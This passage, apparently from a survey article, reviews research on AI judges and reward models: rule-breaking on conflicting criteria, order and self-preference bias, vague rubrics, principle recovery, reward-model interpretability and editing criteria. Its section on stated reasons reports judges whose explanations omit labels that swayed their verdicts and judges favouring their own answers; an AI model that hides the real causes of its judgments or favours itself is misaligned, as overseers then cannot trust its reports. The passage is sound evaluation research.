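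In the main experiment, the judges received the correct result for each criterion and a complete rule for reaching a verdict, so they didn't have to read the answers. An answer won if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the answers were equal on every criterion, the judge had to report that they were equal. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to report that the winner was undetermined. The prompt forbade weights, priorities and majority voting.

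Six open-weight models took the test without reasoning first. All six correctly judged all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 equal pairs. They named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B and ran every pair again.

| Model | Conflicts in which it named a winner | Pairs with the same answer chosen in both orders | Pairs with the same label chosen in both orders |
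|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10% | 102 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 18% | 62 | 11 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22% | 165 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 72 | 78 |
| GLM-4-9B | 81% | 176 | 766 |

In 577 cases a model chose the same answer in both orders, and every time that answer was ahead on more criteria. The models had used the majority vote that the prompt forbade. GLM-4-9B had the highest rate, 81%, but it mostly picked the same label whichever answer carried it, so its rate reflects a preference for a position more than a judgment about trade-offs.

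Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. Three models with reasoning switched on judged every possible combination of results on the five criteria, and they broke the rule in 2 of the 9,720 judgments where the results conflicted. They also got every clear winner and every tie right, so they weren't avoiding errors by calling everything undetermined.

But most rubrics contain no rule for conflicts. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model from OpenAI, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for a total of 400 cases. With the explicit rule in the prompt, it never named a winner. They then removed the rule, asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall assessment, and allowed the model to answer that the winner was undetermined. It named a winner in 176 cases, all of which it had marked as conflicts. In 119 of these (29.8% of the 400), it gave no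 trade-off to justify the choice.

That figure probably overstates the model's tendency to omit explanations. The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, and 52 of the 119 replies contained only the comparisons and the verdict. On ordinary chatbot answers, the same model named a winner in 36 conflicts and left the trade-off unstated in only six of them.

When one answer led on more criteria, the judge either picked that answer or named no winner. It named a winner in 5% of cases where each answer led on one criterion, 66% where the lead was two to one, and 96% where it was four to one. Counting criteria gives them equal weight, so if a developer splits accuracy into three criteria and leaves safety as one, a judge that counts will give accuracy three times the weight of safety.

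### When the rule is right and the scores are someone else's

A judge that follows an explicit rule may still disagree with people about the individual criteria. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then give an overall verdict. For 23 pairs, all four people agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol, prompted with an explicit rule not to name a winner when the criteria conflict, still named one in 16 of 45 valid attempts. Another reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, did so in 35 of 46. Neither model broke the rule, because each had scored the criteria differently from the raters and found no conflict in its own scores.

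An experiment without any AI judge shows how much the source of the scores matters. Pan and colleagues applied their strict rule, under which an answer wins only if it scores higher on at least one criterion and lower on none, to one rater's own scores on the three criteria. In 2,707 comparisons, the result contradicted that rater's overall verdict 16 times (0.6%). When they replaced the rater's scores with the average of the other three raters' scores and kept everything else the same, the result contradicted the rater's verdict 780 times (28.8%). Using a single other rater's scores instead of the average raised disagreement by a similar amount, 29.4 percentage points on a slightly smaller set, so averaging did not cause the increase.

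The 0.6% may look better than it should, because people who have already picked a favourite may adjust their criterion scores to fit it, which would make their scores and verdict agree almost automatically. The substitution result doesn't depend on this. Even when people score answers on the same three named criteria and the same rule is applied to their scores, they often favour different answers. A judge that reproduced one rater perfectly would therefore still often disagree with the next. A developer who writes "helpful" in a prompt hasn't specified whose idea of helpfulness the judge should apply.

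### Vague words

The wording of a criterion can leave a judge room to choose its own interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what happens when a term has several legitimate readings and a language model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. The paper distinguishes ambiguous words, which have several distinct meanings, from vague words, which have one meaning without a clear boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague. A developer can deal with ambiguity by writing a definition, but the definition may still be vague. If "harmful" is defined as emotional harm, for example, the judge must still decide how much distress is enough.

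The invented prompt about flattery in the first section has the same gap. The judge must decide how good a story has to be to deserve the word "stunning", and the verdict won't show that the judge made this decision.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, who had several judge models apply the principles in Anthropic's constitution to the same scenarios. The judges disagreed about what counts as benefiting humanity in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues treat the disagreement as inconsistency and propose tighter rules or a fixed way of interpreting them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it shows that reasonable moral positions differ. They also think unanimity might be more worrying, because it would make one interpretation look like the only one.

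Their objection applies best to words such as "fair" or "legitimate", whose meaning people dispute on political and moral grounds. It is weaker for a criterion such as "uses at most 12 words". They accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful. Their paper is a conceptual argument with examples, so it doesn't measure how often that choice does damage. Their most useful point for a developer is that agreement between judges can't show that a criterion was clear, because the judges may all have interpreted an unclear criterion in the same way.

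### Standards that raters never wrote down

Professional raters also develop habits that aren't written in the rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave the same written criteria to three inexpensive language models and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared the verdicts with human labels on nine datasets, seven of which used graded scales. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. On six of the seven, the three language models and one of the decision models, Jev, gave lower marks on average than people did.

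The gap was widest for essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, which trained raters had marked from 1 to 5. Two raters gave the same mark 51% of the time, while the AI judges matched the human label 14% to 30% of the time. The descriptions of the grammar levels differ mainly in words of quantity, such as "many errors" and "some errors". Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters had learned how many errors are normal for these students, whereas the judges had only the written descriptions. In one essay with errors in nearly every clause, both raters gave grammar a 2, and all the judges gave it a 1.

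Several details support this account. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised every mark by one level, exact agreement with the raters rose to between 47% and 60% for the language models and Jev, so the judges' marking too low overall accounted for much of the error. The same judges came closest to the raters on cohesion, where the descriptions name features a reader can point to, such as transitional words. A criterion about how interesting a reply is had identical wording for two collections of dialogues, but the judges marked about a level too low on one collection and close to the raters on the other, perhaps because the raters had compared each reply with others in the same collection.

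In some cases the judges followed the written criteria more closely than the human raters did. For example, one answer about computer hardware falsely claimed that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of three raters still rated it "entirely accurate", the top level, while every judge rated it "partially accurate". The judges' rating would suit a developer who wants the written standard applied, but not one who wants to predict what raters will accept.

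This explanation is tentative, as Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge. They inferred the hidden conventions from the judges' errors and did not run an experiment that added one to the criteria. The judges may also all tend to avoid top marks. The best evidence against the explanation comes from the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider. It received the same text about the essays, and in one configuration it matched the human mark 51% of the time, as often as the raters matched each other. Nothing known about Decider's training explains this result.

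### What the wording of a rubric gives away

A judge may also react to how a criterion is worded. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's pass or fail verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer. The criteria came from HealthBench, in which clinicians write specific requirements for medical conversations. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives passes and fails equal weight, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Words such as "not" and "fail" were associated with failing verdicts, as were longer criteria on average.

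A fair judge's verdicts can also be predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. More answers will fail a criterion that demands the exact starting dose of a drug than one that asks for general advice. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also varied the answer and the criterion separately. With the criterion fixed, they gave the judge one answer written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. The verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and it changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another.

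These results are poor, but they come from one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model wrote the reversed answers and criteria. The researchers inspected these by hand, but some reversals may still have been imperfect, and a rambling answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. GPT-6.1-sol read the raw text of 400 TradeoffBench cases with a clear winner or a tie and got all of them right under both sets of instructions. The poor results are therefore weak evidence about the best current judges, though they are a good reason to run the same reversal test on any judge before using it.

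### Order and authorship

Two influences on verdicts appear in no rubric at all, namely the order of the answers and whether the judge wrote one of them.

Recent judges vary greatly in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models in March and April 2026, showing each pair of answers in both orders. If order had no effect, a judge would choose each position half the time. The rate differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, which means that Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen also gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, so repeating a question doesn't reveal the bias. A preference for longer answers, a well-known fault of earlier judges, had nearly disappeared under the one prompt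 the study used.

Individual verdicts can change with the order even when the average bias is near zero, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Norman and colleagues measured this for 16 judges, and the median share of verdicts that changed was 9% on Zheng and colleagues' chatbot questions and 17% on the harder *JudgeBench*. The bias also depends on the material being judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small bias of 0.041 on the chatbot questions, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it strongly favoured whichever of two summaries came second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral.

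Norman and colleagues had switched off reasoning in the models that normally use it, which might have made their results worse. But order effects also appear in models that reason. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared an original piece of machine learning research with a version containing a planted flaw in its method, and often picked the original in one order but not the other. When a judge was right in only one order, another model checked the explanation it gave for the correct verdict. The more capable judges had identified the planted flaw in more than 86% of these explanations. They could find the flaw, but whether it decided their verdict still depended on the order.

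Judges also favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models from four developers answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight models favoured their own. Answer quality can't explain the difference, because the comparison is between rankings of the same answers.

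The effect persisted when judges were given a rubric with five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. Revealing the authors' names reduced it by only about a tenth of a place. In longer simulated consultations, it was roughly half as large. A model's training shapes both what it writes and what it rates highly, so it will tend to rate its own answers highly. Ansari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which judges gave higher ratings than people did to text that was predictable to the judge model. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses a model to choose between that model's answers and a rival's will get a biased comparison.

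In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family chose the response shown first about 88% of the time. It disagreed with a balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, which could be mistaken for extreme favouritism towards some family of models. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this position bias, but not a judge's bias towards its own style, which calls for judges from several developers.

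### Can developers close the gaps?

The best defence of prompted judges is that a developer can find a missing trade-off and write it down. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts when it had no rule for them, and in none when it was given a rule a few sentences long. Nobody can repair a trained reward model this way, because its trade-offs were never written in words.

A rule that leaves every conflict undecided is of limited use, so Pan and colleagues tried partial rules on the HUMAINE data. One rule allowed each of the four criteria any weight from 0.2 to 0.4, so an answer that leads on three and trails on one wins under every allowed weighting. This rule settled an extra 2.5% of comparisons. These new decisions differed from people's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where no criterion was in conflict.

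They also tried to infer the trade-offs from the raters' own verdicts. For each of 80 MultiPref raters, they looked for weightings that could have produced up to four earlier verdicts on conflicting pairs, and found at least one for 78 of the raters. The resulting rules decided 110 more comparisons. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the rules got 16 of them (15%) wrong. Writing the trade-off down makes it visible, but a few examples are not enough to get it right, at least with simple weights.

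Clearer wording has given mixed results. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a method that fixes the reading of each criterion in advance, ties each score to evidence in the text and adjusts the scores to the scale that human raters use. Its scores matched human scores more closely than those of other methods in most of the settings tested. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most, without consulting people. On one of three datasets, news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another more, but not detectably more with human experts. On the other two, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The results probably differ because the first method used information about human scoring, while Han and Kim's editor model could make a clause more definite but had no information about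 what the experts meant by it.

The other reply is that people also fill gaps in the criteria without saying how. Pan and colleagues looked at the overall verdicts on the 23 MultiPref pairs where four raters agreed which answer each criterion favored and the criteria conflicted. On seven pairs, raters chose opposite winners. On four of those, the opposing raters had given the same scores on every criterion, including how strongly they preferred each answer. They must have weighed the criteria differently or relied on something outside the three criteria, but the data don't record which. Preference data for reward models contain many such verdicts.

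It is therefore unfair to criticize only prompted judges for silent value completion, though it affects trained reward models differently. Ouyang and colleagues' 40 contractors presumably filled the same gap in different ways, and their disagreements showed in the data, even if ordinary training then averaged them out. A single judge that decides by counting criteria will do so in every comparison, so its verdicts will look consistent.

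Developers can use a judge's inconsistency to find gaps in a policy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts differ, the system marks the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. The system won't catch a gap that the model fills the same way under every paraphrase, for example by habitually counting criteria.

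## Can anyone see which criteria produced a score?

Nobody can yet say with confidence which criteria produced a particular score from either a reward model or an AI judge. An auditor can read a judge's instructions but can't see how the judge interprets them. With a reward model, an auditor can study the training data, and sometimes the weights, but the criteria aren't written in either. The best evidence in both cases comes from altering something and checking whether the score changes.

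| What an auditor can examine | Trained reward model | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | The labelers' instructions, which the model itself never receives | The prompt, which the judge receives every time |
| Past choices | The comparisons, without the labelers' reasons | Any worked examples in the prompt |
| Output | One number per answer | A verdict, often with written reasoning and a score for each criterion |
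| Weights | Those of the reward model, if the developer releases them | Those of the language model, if its developer releases them |

### Recovering principles from comparisons

Although comparisons come without reasons, a language model can propose some. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, ran Constitutional AI backwards. They started with labelled comparisons and looked for a short list of principles, called a constitution, that would reproduce the labels. Their method has five steps:

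1. A language model reads one comparison at a time and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The method picks one principle at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
4. A language model tests each remaining principle on every comparison. It reports which answer the principle favours, or that the principle doesn't apply.
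5. The method discards principles that don't help to predict the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct predictions minus wrong ones and keeps the top few.

If "select the more concise answer" applies to 40 of 100 comparisons and predicts the label in 28, it is wrong in the other 12. Its net score for ranking is therefore 28 − 12 = 16.

To test the finished list, Findeis and colleagues put it in a judge's prompt and had the judge label the comparisons again. The aim is to find the list c, with at most n principles, that maximises

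agreement( p₀, p_M(c) )

Here p₀ stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels the judge model M produces when given the list c. Agreement is the percentage of labels that match.

High agreement can be misleading because language models already share many common human preferences and may reproduce the labels without a list of principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons. GPT-4o extracted principles from 65 reversed comparisons and labelled 65 new ones. It agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time with the list and 27% without it. With 324 comparisons for each step, the figures were 61% and 34%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with GPT-4o's lists, so the result in 2024 depended on which model applied the principles.

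The method can also expose habits that a developer might not want to teach. In AlpacaEval, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to about 12% of comparisons and predicted the winner in 73% of those. A principle favouring neutrality over information predicted 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, but 41% in Chatbot Arena, another dataset. A developer who trained on PRISM would therefore reward a trait that Chatbot Arena's users tended to reject.

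Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle which predicts people's choices need not be the reason for them, and that several different lists may fit those choices equally well. The method also works much better on artificial data than on real data. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, tested the original method and two improved versions. On comparisons built from five known principles, the extracted lists reproduced 92% to 94% of the labels. On Anthropic's real harmlessness data, all three versions reproduced about 61%. A list of irrelevant preferences, such as cats over dogs, reproduced 56.6%, so the extracted principles added only about four percentage points. Some principles were also too narrow to be useful, such as one that favoured answers engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

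Even a good list of principles doesn't settle what to do when they conflict, and this same gap allows silent value completion. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using six language models and three datasets. They applied each list in two main ways. In one, a judge read all the principles and chose an answer. In the other, a model reported which answer each principle favoured, and a program counted the votes. The two procedures picked the same answer 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On new comparisons, the judge matched the human choice 64.5% of the time, and the vote count matched it 60.7% of the time. Clifford and colleagues think some of the judge's advantage came from preferences of its own that were not in the list.

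Different models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a comparison, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model that repeated the task agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so randomness explains only some of the disagreement between models.

Clifford and colleagues reduced the first problem by discarding weak principles early and rewriting mediocre ones, using examples where each had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the judge and the vote count rose to 78.4%, and the vote count became nearly as accurate as the judge, at 64.6% against 65.5%. An auditor can check a vote count by hand, and on this evidence using such a readable rule loses little accuracy. Decision trees, which are also easy to read, did worse. A tree needs at least 32,768 end points to reproduce an exact majority vote over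 31 principles, so a tree small enough to read must leave out most of them. Rewriting the principles did not clearly help different models interpret them alike. A list of principles explains a dataset only together with the model and procedure that apply it.

Researchers can also find patterns in comparisons by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers for a text as a combination of a few "features". They name each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) use these features to separate what a dataset can measure from what its labelers preferred. If no pair of answers differs in humour, for example, researchers can't learn from the dataset whether labelers like it. Across seven datasets, the paper traces most of the predictable part of people's choices to a small number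 of readable features.

A more direct method is to ask the people who made the choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) first has a language model list reasons for choosing each option and condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. It then finds the direction in a text model's internal numbers that corresponds to each dimension. After each choice, people see a written description of what the preference model would infer about them and can correct it.

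In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the preference model predicted new choices better when it was restricted to the named dimensions, and better still with people's corrections. Neither experiment used chatbot answers, which are harder to summarise. The named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among chatbot answers, compared with 14% to 17% among dilemmas, films and wines.

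### Reading a reward model's weights

Principles recovered from the data describe what a reward model could have learned, which may differ from what it did learn. Researchers with access to the weights can study the model directly. Exhaustive token search, described earlier, needs only the scores, but other methods trace how the model computes them.

The usual reward model is convenient to study because its last step is just the weighted sum described earlier. If h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

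r = w · h + b

If h is (2, −1, 3) and w is (0.5, 1, 0.2), the score is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, plus b. Each layer of the model adds its own list of numbers to h, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per layer, plus b. If an early layer added (1, 0, 1) and a later one added (1, −1, 2), they contributed 0.7 and −0.1. Researchers can therefore use w to measure how far any layer's output, or any feature from a sparse autoencoder, points in the direction that raises the score. A chatbot has no single direction like this, because it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

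In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) turned this idea into a software library and tested it on two open 32-layer reward models, using about 695 comparisons. Skywork-Reward produces a single score, while ArmoRM scores 19 objectives and combines the scores in proportions that depend on the prompt. In Skywork-Reward, the preferred answer's lead reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through, and the point varied much more from pair to pair.

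Nadaf's main finding was that a part's contribution to the score did not reliably show how much the score depended on that part. Nadaf ranked the parts by contribution, then by how much the score changed when the library replaced a part's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected one. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 in Skywork-Reward and −0.027 in ArmoRM, where +1 would be a perfect match. In one Skywork-Reward example, the last layer contributed most to the score, but swapping its output had almost no effect, while swapping part of the first layer had the largest effect.

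Nadaf explains the mismatch by redundancy, meaning that other parts compensate for the one that changes. Redundancy can't fully explain the mismatch in the last layer, because no later layer could compensate for it. A simpler possibility is that the last layer adds about the same amount to both answers, which would give it a large contribution but little influence on which answer wins. The swapping test takes about half an hour per comparison, and Nadaf ran it on only three comparisons per model, which is enough to show that contributions can mislead but not how often they do.

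The library also looks for directions that correspond to concepts. In Skywork-Reward, pushing the hidden state in the direction of "agreement" raised the score by about one point per unit, more than for any other concept. But pushing it towards "confidence" raised the score by 0.77, and towards "hedging", roughly the opposite, by 0.71. At least one of those directions probably contains something besides the concept it is named after. The test also adds little to Nadaf's earlier measurement of each direction's alignment with w, because all six effects are 2.8 to 3.0 times the alignment.

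Other researchers build readable features into the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) places the scoring layer directly on top of a sparse autoencoder's features, so each score is a weighted sum of named features. The sum shows exactly how much each feature added, but a person or a model still has to decide what the feature means. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features in an existing reward model that bear on safety. As Nadaf points out, none of these tools works on companies' private reward models, including those behind most leading chatbots.

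### Do the written criteria determine a judge's verdict?

An auditor can read a judge's criteria in its prompt, but a criterion can appear there without affecting the verdict. The auditor can test this by changing the criterion and checking whether the verdict changes. In their reversal test, Bagaria and colleagues changed the criterion to its opposite, and a small judge usually gave the same verdict, so the criterion did not explain those verdicts.

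A simpler test is to delete the criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges graded answers with a rubric that included the official answer. Removing the criteria and the descriptions of each level, while keeping the official answer, made no measurable difference to the grades. The criteria, which an auditor would read first, therefore did not produce the grades. The judges may still have applied the right standard, because the official answer conveys much of what a good answer needs.

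*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines such tests into a definition of a valid judge. Such a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that doesn't affect the quality being judged and changes it after a small edit that does. A judge could fail this test and still often agree with people, since predictors that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. They reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot questions.

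When a judge scores each criterion before giving an overall verdict, an auditor can check whether the scores account for the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this schematic adherence. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation, which fits the formula

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error

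where each f is the judge's own score on one criterion and each β is the weight that fits best. It also fits a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores. The result is R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the better formula explains. The paper cites values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. At 0.10, the criterion scores account for almost none of the verdict.

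Random inconsistency also lowers R², so a low value doesn't prove that a hidden criterion affected the score. A judge that picks a favourite first and then marks it up on every criterion would have very high schematic adherence, even though the criteria didn't determine its choice.

### Are a judge's stated reasons its real ones?

Many judges also explain their verdicts. Researchers test these explanations by adding a cue that should not affect the verdict. If the cue changes the verdict but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause.

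Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judge models on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short creative texts. They gave each answer an invented label, for example dating one to 2025 and the other to 1950. They then swapped the labels, without changing the texts, and measured how much the judge's rate of picking the first answer changed. The average change was about 18 percentage points for the factual explanations and 23 for the creative texts. The judges mentioned the labels in about 10% of the reasons they gave for their choices on the factual pairs and about 2% on the creative pairs.

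The averages hide large differences:

| Judge | Material | Labels | Change in choices | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Creative | New or old | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Creative | Educated or uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Creative | New or old | 16 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual | New or old | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual | Black or white author | 3 points | 46% |

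Explanations left out cues that affected the judges' choices, but the last row shows the opposite error. Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping the ethnicity labels barely changed its choices. Labels for the author's gender had little effect on any of the six judges, and no explanation mentioned them.

An earlier experiment of the same design, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never acknowledged the labels that had swayed them. The judges in both studies are old by late-2026 standards. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the choice first and a brief reason second, so the explanation can't have influenced the choice. Judges that reason before they decide might do better, but the experiment doesn't test them.

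*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't name the hint that influenced it. A label such as "1950" might prompt a judge to look harder for outdated facts, and the judge might then report real errors. Its explanation would then be accurate but incomplete. Admissions that a hint had an influence are also hard to detect. In the same paper, an automatic detector found only 31% of the real admissions in 100 cases that people had marked. These objections cast doubt on any exact figure for how often judges hide their reasons, but an auditor still can't learn from the explanation that the label mattered.

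In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) examine AI judges' explanations separately from their verdicts. The judges compared summaries written by language models with summaries from older software. The five conditions were no source labels, true labels, swapped labels, an impressive but meaningless badge, and swapped labels followed by the true ones. When swapped labels had not changed the verdict, Tapwal and colleagues checked whether the explanation had still shifted to suit the labels, which they call rationalization bias. They report substantial effects on both verdicts and explanations.

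Their remedy is to make the judge record its evidence before scoring. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone and ranks them by score. Judges were markedly less sensitive to labels under this procedure than when they were simply asked for a verdict. An auditor can also check the quotations against the source. A label could still influence which passages the judge quotes, so the notes may be accurate but one-sided.

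### Auditing a single verdict

Suppose a developer finds that the flattering reply to the short story beat the critical one. If a prompted judge made the choice, an auditor can check the prompt for a sentence about flattery. If there is one, the auditor can delete, reverse or move it and run the judge again, which takes a few more queries. If the verdict never changes, the sentence didn't decide this case, and the auditor still won't know what did.

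A reward model has no written criteria, so an auditor can't delete one and see how the score changes. The auditor can remove the word "stunning" from the reply and score it again to see how much that word affected the score. Searching the training comparisons may also show that flattering answers often won. But the auditor can't tell from the score whether the model was rewarding flattery, warmth or enthusiasm, since one word can express all three. To test whether the suspect comparisons were responsible, the auditor would have to remove them and retrain the model.

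## What does it take to change a criterion?

A developer can change a criterion in a prompted judge by editing one sentence of the prompt, but changing one in a trained reward model requires changing the training comparisons and training the model again. Both then need testing. For the judge, testing is most of the work, because an edit can fail to change the verdicts it was meant to change and alter others.

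Suppose a chatbot's scorer has long favoured short answers, and users complain that the answers leave things out. The developer decides that completeness now matters more than brevity.

### The edit in a reward model

When a developer changes a criterion, the old comparisons still record the old preference. Suppose each of 10,000 comparisons pairs a short, incomplete answer with a longer, complete one, and labelers chose the short answer 60% of the time. If the reward model treats all these pairs alike, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the short answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The developer rewrites the labelers' instructions and collects 5,000 new comparisons of the same kind, in which labelers choose the complete answer 80% of the time. Over all 15,000 comparisons, labelers have chosen the complete answer 8,000 times and the short one 7,000 times, so the complete answer scores higher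 by only ln(8/7), or 0.13. If labelers also relabeled the old pairs and chose the complete answer at the new rate, the difference would grow to ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

Relabelling is awkward because the data don't show which choices depended on brevity. Another option is to give old comparisons less weight. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work that reduces their weight exponentially with age, which limits the error when preferences drift. If the weight falls by 10% a month, a year-old comparison counts about 28% as much as a new one. But this also weakens the old comparisons' influence on how the reward model scores accuracy and tone, which the developer didn't want to change.

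The new data can have side effects too. Complete answers tend to be longer, so the reward model may learn to reward length. To prevent this, the developer needs extra pairs in which a short, complete answer beats a padded one. Even careful additions can overcorrect, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' extra pairs did for structure and flattery. Differences inherited from the base model are even harder to change and may require 100,000 comparisons or more.

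*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta made such corrections to the reward models behind its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. The team collected extra preference pairs to correct it and changed the chatbot's own training examples. Failures to answer in the right language fell from 75% to 1.5%. When the twelfth version of the chatbot used too many emoji, the team changed the labelers' guidelines and the mix of data, and emoji use fell over the next three versions. To catch side effects, they tracked a dozen measures, such as answer length, preachiness and needless refusals, across all 15 versions. Meta deployed eight of those versions between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month.

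Checking for side effects also requires more than one test. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), retraining made a reward model for image captions better at selecting captions from a policy's output but lowered its accuracy on a standard benchmark.

### The edit in a judge

Suppose a developer decides that an AI judge should give less weight to brevity, but doesn't decide how much less. The judge's prompt says, "Prefer the shorter answer unless it contains an error." The developer replaces this with, "Prefer the answer that covers everything the user asked for. Use length only to choose between equally complete answers." The new wording is more precise than the original decision because it makes brevity a tie-breaker.

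To test the edit, the developer needs some pairs whose verdicts should change and others whose verdicts should not:

| Pair | Old verdict | Intended new verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Short and incomplete against long and complete | Short answer | Complete answer |
| Short and complete against the same content with padding | Short answer | Short answer |
| Short, correct and incomplete against long and complete with a factual error | Correct answer | Correct answer |

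The last row shows a mistake in the new sentence, which no longer mentions errors. A judge that follows it literally will now choose the answer with the error.

Some verdicts will change even if the developer edits nothing. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 maths and coding questions, always using the same answers. When Yorke ran the same prompt again, 21.2% of the outcomes changed between a win, a loss and a tie. With a prompt that put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those of the original. Reruns of the new prompt disagreed with each other 19.3% of the time, so Yorke estimates the effect of the edit as

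26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) / 2 ≈ 6.7 percentage points

Without the reruns, a developer would have overestimated the effect about fourfold. The average score moved by half a point out of 100, so a developer who looked only at that would have concluded that the edit did almost nothing.

Most of the instability was in close calls. When the judge was rerun with nothing changed, the outcome changed for about 43% of tied pairs and about 5% of pairs where the judge had a strong preference. Pairs with a clear right answer are therefore a better test of an edit, but if the verdicts will be used as preference data, the developer also needs to know what happens to close calls.

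Prompt edits that don't mention the criteria can change a judge's decisions more than edits that do. When Yorke asked for the verdict alone, which also removed instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, 41.6% of outcomes changed and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), rewording a prompt while keeping its meaning moved about 30% of scores by one point, although overall agreement with human ratings stayed about the same. By contrast, the small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested usually kept its verdict even when they reversed the criterion.

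### Reward models that accept new principles

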